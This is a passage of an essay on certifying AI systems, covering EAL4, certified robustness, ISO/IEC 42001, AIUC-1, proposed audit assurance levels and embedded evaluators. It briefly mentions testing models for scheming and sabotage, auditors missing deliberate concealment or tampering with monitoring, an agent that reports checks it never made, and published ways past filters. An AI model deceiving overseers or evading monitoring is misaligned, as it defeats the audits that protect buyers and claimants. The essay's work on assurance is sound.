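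The publicity encouraged a broader reading. The press release, quoted in a message by jim (2002) to a cryptography mailing list, was headlined "Achieves Highest Level of Security Evaluation", although EAL4 is the fourth of seven levels. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* lists the exact editions, service pack and repair that the certificate covers, which is good practice. But its summary for customers presents the evaluation as dependable because independent laboratories did it, and omits the assumption about friendly users.

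Even without the publicity, a buyer could easily have misunderstood the number. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) points out that an EAL4 product isn't necessarily more secure than an EAL2 product. In Shapiro's example, a buyer needs software that paints the screen black, but an evaluator could certify at EAL4 that a program reliably paints it red.

Shapiro overstated his case when he wrote that an EAL4 evaluation needn't examine the software at all. The description of EAL4 that jim quotes includes a sample of the implementation and an independent search for vulnerabilities. Shapiro did acknowledge that Microsoft had used the most complete profile available for operating systems. The certificate was accurate within its scope, but buyers had to find and read a second document to learn how little it covered.

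### When the guarantee is a mathematical proof

Stronger evidence doesn't prevent this kind of misreading. Some image classifiers come with a mathematical guarantee, called certified robustness, that changing an image by less than a set amount will not change its label. Researchers developed these guarantees because attackers can fool a classifier with changes too small for a person to notice.

One method adds random noise to many copies of an image and lets the classifier vote on them. The guaranteed distance is

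r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(w) − Φ⁻¹(s))

Here σ is the amount of noise, w is a lower limit on the winning label's share of the votes, and s is an upper limit on the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. A more decisive vote gives a larger distance.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the proof covers whether the label will change, not whether it is correct. They describe a classifier that gives every image the same label with a 0.75 share of the vote. Suppose the benefits agency bought such a classifier to detect forged payslips, and it voted 75% "genuine" and 25% "forged" whatever the image showed. Then r would be (σ/2) × (0.674 + 0.674), or about 0.67σ, for every payslip. The detector would label every forgery "genuine", with the same guarantee as an honest payslip.

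The guarantee is still useful to a buyer who has separate evidence that the labels are right and knows that attackers can make only small changes. But it may not cover a rotated image, and it applies equally to an image that someone has already altered. Cullen and colleagues worry that users who see the word "certified" will drop their other defences. They also warn that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where to look for a successful attack.

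### Certificates a vendor can get now

The best-known international certificate for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, applies to an organisation rather than a model. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit in which auditors first review the documents and design of the organisation's system for managing AI, then check whether it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with annual audits in between.

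A certified company has shown that it has a process for finding and handling AI risks. That makes it more likely that someone has asked the agency's four questions, but the certificate doesn't contain the answers. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* rates the standard "strong" for assurance and for covering a system's whole life, but "none" for evidence of real-world impact.

AIUC-1 is closer to what the benefits agency needs, because it applies to AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and harm to society. According to Sensiba, an auditing firm that offers the certification, auditors must review production code, settings and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it can pass. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the other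 part of the process, an audit of the policies and operations of the company seeking certification.

| Question | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Host security | Checks how the company manages AI risks, but doesn't test the servers | Reviews code, settings and logs; has controls for security and data |
| Capability | Checks that the company has a process for evaluating its AI | Has controls for reliability; an agency would still need success rates on its own claims |
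| Propensity | Checks the process only | Tests how the agent responds to hostile prompts, which is weak evidence of its behaviour on ordinary claims |
| Misuse potential | Checks the process only | Tests resistance to attack and requires guardrails, but a guardrail test doesn't measure uplift |

The wording of individual controls matters too. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists two controls on catastrophic misuse and cyberattacks, both of which call for the company to "implement or document" guardrails. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model may reasonably document the developer's filters instead of building its own. But a buyer who sees a mark for "society" could assume someone had tested those filters in this agent.

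The startup also has a conflict of interest because it fills several roles. It wrote the standard, and according to the Cloud Security Alliance, the startup's team looks for gaps before the audit and helps the company close them, which usually takes four to eight weeks. Zeltser, a security specialist, notes that the startup also runs the technical retests between annual audits. Outside auditors limit the conflict, but the applicant presumably pays them, as companies pay their FedRAMP assessors. Zeltser thinks the certificate's weight will depend on its structure, its governance and whether the market accepts it.

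An agency should also ask which agent the certificate covers. Companies with several agents choose which ones to submit, typically starting with the riskiest. That is a sensible order, but a vendor could display the mark on a website that sells five agents when only one has passed.

### Three proposals from 2026

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the leading developers. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for these companies and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

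| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; logs, safety cases and interviews, and the power to remove safeguards for testing | Problems in areas nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
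| 3, high | Years; full access to models, staff and major decisions | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 not yet possible. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo Research and the startup behind AIUC-1, so they know the practical problems but would also gain from more auditing.

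Like the Common Criteria's levels, these measure confidence in a conclusion. An auditor could reach level 3 and be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible. If a company advertised "level 3" without the conclusion, buyers would probably take it as a sign of good safeguards, repeating the mistake made with Windows 2000.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* argues that careful companies can't prove they are careful, so buyers discount everyone's promises and nobody earns a return on safety. It cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. It proposes independent certification in tiers, with the higher tiers requiring evidence of benefit as well as safety. Of the ten existing instruments it reviews, it rates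 only the Swiss Digital Trust Label "strong" for giving buyers a usable signal.

One of its models is LEED, a rating for green buildings. LEED awards points in several categories, so a building can earn a certificate without doing well in all of them. This works for energy and water, where a saving in one can make up for a little waste in the other, but it suits the benefits agency badly because excellent encryption doesn't make up for false reports about claimants' payslips.

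The prototype in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* avoids this problem because the weakest stage sets the overall rating. Assessors rate five stages of a system's life, from its purpose to its monitoring, by interviewing everyone from managers to users and inspecting data and code. The researchers tried the method on two real systems, one of which helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They call the results exploratory, and nobody has yet shown that the method makes systems better.

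### The lowest mark or the average

The table compares two ways of scoring four invented benefits agents, the weakest-stage rule and an average. A score of 1 means the assessors lacked access, 2 is a failure, and 3 and 4 are passes.

| Agent | Ratings for the five stages | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent, but nobody planned how to switch it off | 4, 4, 4, 4, 2 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Adequate throughout | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
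| Poor throughout | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Excellent where inspected, with one stage closed to assessors | 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 | 1 | 3.4 |

An average would give first place to the agent that can't be switched off. The weakest-stage rule puts the adequate agent first, which is surely right for a system that decides whether people can pay their rent. But the rule also gives the same rating of 2 to an agent with one serious fault and an agent that is poor in every way. The first agent's vendor might fix the fault in a week, but a buyer who saw only the overall rating wouldn't know to ask about it.

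The rule is also sensitive to assessors' mistakes. The prototype has 82 marks, one for process and one for outcomes in each of 41 subcategories. On the most natural reading of the rule, a single lowest mark limits the whole system to a 2. If assessors wrongly gave that mark 1% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, a good system would have a 1 − 0.99⁸², or 56%, chance of receiving at least one. If all 82 marks were averaged instead, a single real failure among otherwise perfect marks would lower the score only from 4 to 3.96.

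The agency can't apply the weakest-stage rule directly to its four answers, because they have no common unit. But it can set a separate minimum for each answer and require all four. That would give the same protection without converting everything into marks from 1 to 4.

### Evaluators who move in

Outside experts already divide the questions among themselves. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Apollo assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage before its release. These are mostly questions of propensity. For the earlier GPT-5, OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside tests of the model's ability to hack, plan laboratory work and act alone for long periods. Someone who reads only one evaluator's findings therefore gets an answer to only part of the agency's question.

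Until recently, evaluators depended heavily on what the company chose to give them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in 2025, the non-public evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

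OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreed on a scope with each of four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which builds tools for studying how models behave) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings). They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Someone inside a company can notice things that no test would reveal, such as a model that staff use every day but never mention in a system card. Brundage and colleagues call it portfolio blindness when auditors examine the best-behaved system and miss a riskier one. The agreed scopes at OpenAI could bring the problem back, because if four groups each examine their own area, nobody may be responsible for a danger that falls between the areas. Anthropic's arrangement gives one group a wider view, but the other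 evaluators see less and can't easily check its work.

METR now works inside both companies, which should make its findings easier to compare, but any blind spot in its methods affects both. Evaluators with deep access also become targets for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

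None of these evaluators issues a certificate for the benefits agent, but the agent's vendor could still quote a favourable METR report in a sales brochure.

### The case for one mark, and for several

A single mark saves money. If 20 agencies each commissioned a level 1 audit at Brundage and colleagues' prices, they would together spend between $6 million and $12 million, whereas one shared audit would cost at most $600,000. A single mark also helps agencies with nobody who can interpret a false-report rate. And it can spread quickly. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* describes how SOC 2, a voluntary report on data security, became nearly compulsory without a law after large companies began to demand it from their suppliers.

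A single mark that requires a vendor to pass in all four areas also makes it harder to hide a weak one. If each area has its own certificate, the vendor can get the two it will pass and never mention the others.

The vendor can still shop for a lenient assessor. Suppose each assessor has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a bad agent. If their mistakes were independent, a vendor that tried five would have about a 41% chance of at least one pass. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent this kind of shopping. A public register of every assessment a vendor starts, including those it abandons, would help more, because a buyer could then see the failed attempts as well as the pass.

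The argument for separate marks is that they are specific enough to be proved wrong. The agency can use its own logs to test the claim "This agent reports checks it hasn't made in at most 60 of 100,000 claims", but it can't test "trustworthy, level 3" that way. Separate marks also let each assessor stay within its expertise, since few organisations are good at both encryption and the psychology of fraud.

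Separate certificates can leave gaps between what each one covers. A security firm might check the servers while a laboratory tests the model through an ordinary customer account, and neither might check that the servers run the model the laboratory tested. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to confirm this only from level 2 upwards. They also want a lead auditor to coordinate the specialists and take responsibility for the result, which would be useful at any level.

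A compromise based on the Common Criteria seems better than either extreme. Agencies that pay benefits could write a shared profile for agents that handle claims. It would set a minimum result for each of the four questions and state the assumptions, such as hostile claimants and busy caseworkers. A lead assessor would certify that an agent meets the profile, and print the four results and the assumptions on the certificate. Inexperienced buyers could look for the profile's name, while experienced buyers could read the numbers.

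Profiles have a poor record, however. Jarvis (2004) observed in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that they hadn't caught on as expected, because they were optional and took independent groups a lot of time and effort to write. A weak profile also produces a weak certificate, as the one used for Windows 2000 did. Government could do the work that independent groups found too slow and difficult. In June 2026, Connecticut passed a law for a pilot in which independent organisations check AI systems against safety objectives that the state defines, so the companies that sell certificates don't decide what the certificates require.

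### When the certificate should lapse

Windows 2000's certificate applied to Service Pack 3 with one specific patch. Customers who installed later security patches were probably safer, but they were no longer using the exact product evaluators had examined. AI products change faster. OpenAI's government service ran on GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and by November the company had reached GPT-6.2. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate issued that April would still have had more than two years left.

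AIUC-1 is better suited to this pace. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, its certificates last 12 months, with technical testing at least every three months. But a vendor that changed models the day after a test might run the new model for almost three months before the next test. FedRAMP certificates also stay valid when the model changes, though they cover only the host. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings expire automatically when the main assumptions behind them stop being true, whatever the date.

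Different events would end different parts of the benefits agent's certificate.

| Event | Host security | Capability | Propensity | Misuse potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor sends payslips to a new subcontractor | Recheck | – | – | – |
| The vendor installs a new model | Recheck if data or access changes | Recheck | Recheck | Recheck |
| The agency rewrites the agent's instructions | – | Recheck the tasks affected | Recheck | Recheck if the agent reveals more |
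| Someone publishes a way past the filters | – | – | – | Recheck |

In the last case nobody has changed the product, so a rule triggered only by updates would not apply. A certificate with one expiry condition for everything would have to lapse at each of these events. If the host changed once a year, the model four times and the instructions six times, and someone published a serious new attack five times, the certificate would lapse 16 times a year, or about every 23 days, and buyers would soon learn to ignore the lapses. If the certificate listed separate results, the lead assessor could suspend only the outdated one, and the agency could decide whether to keep the agent running while someone repeated that test.
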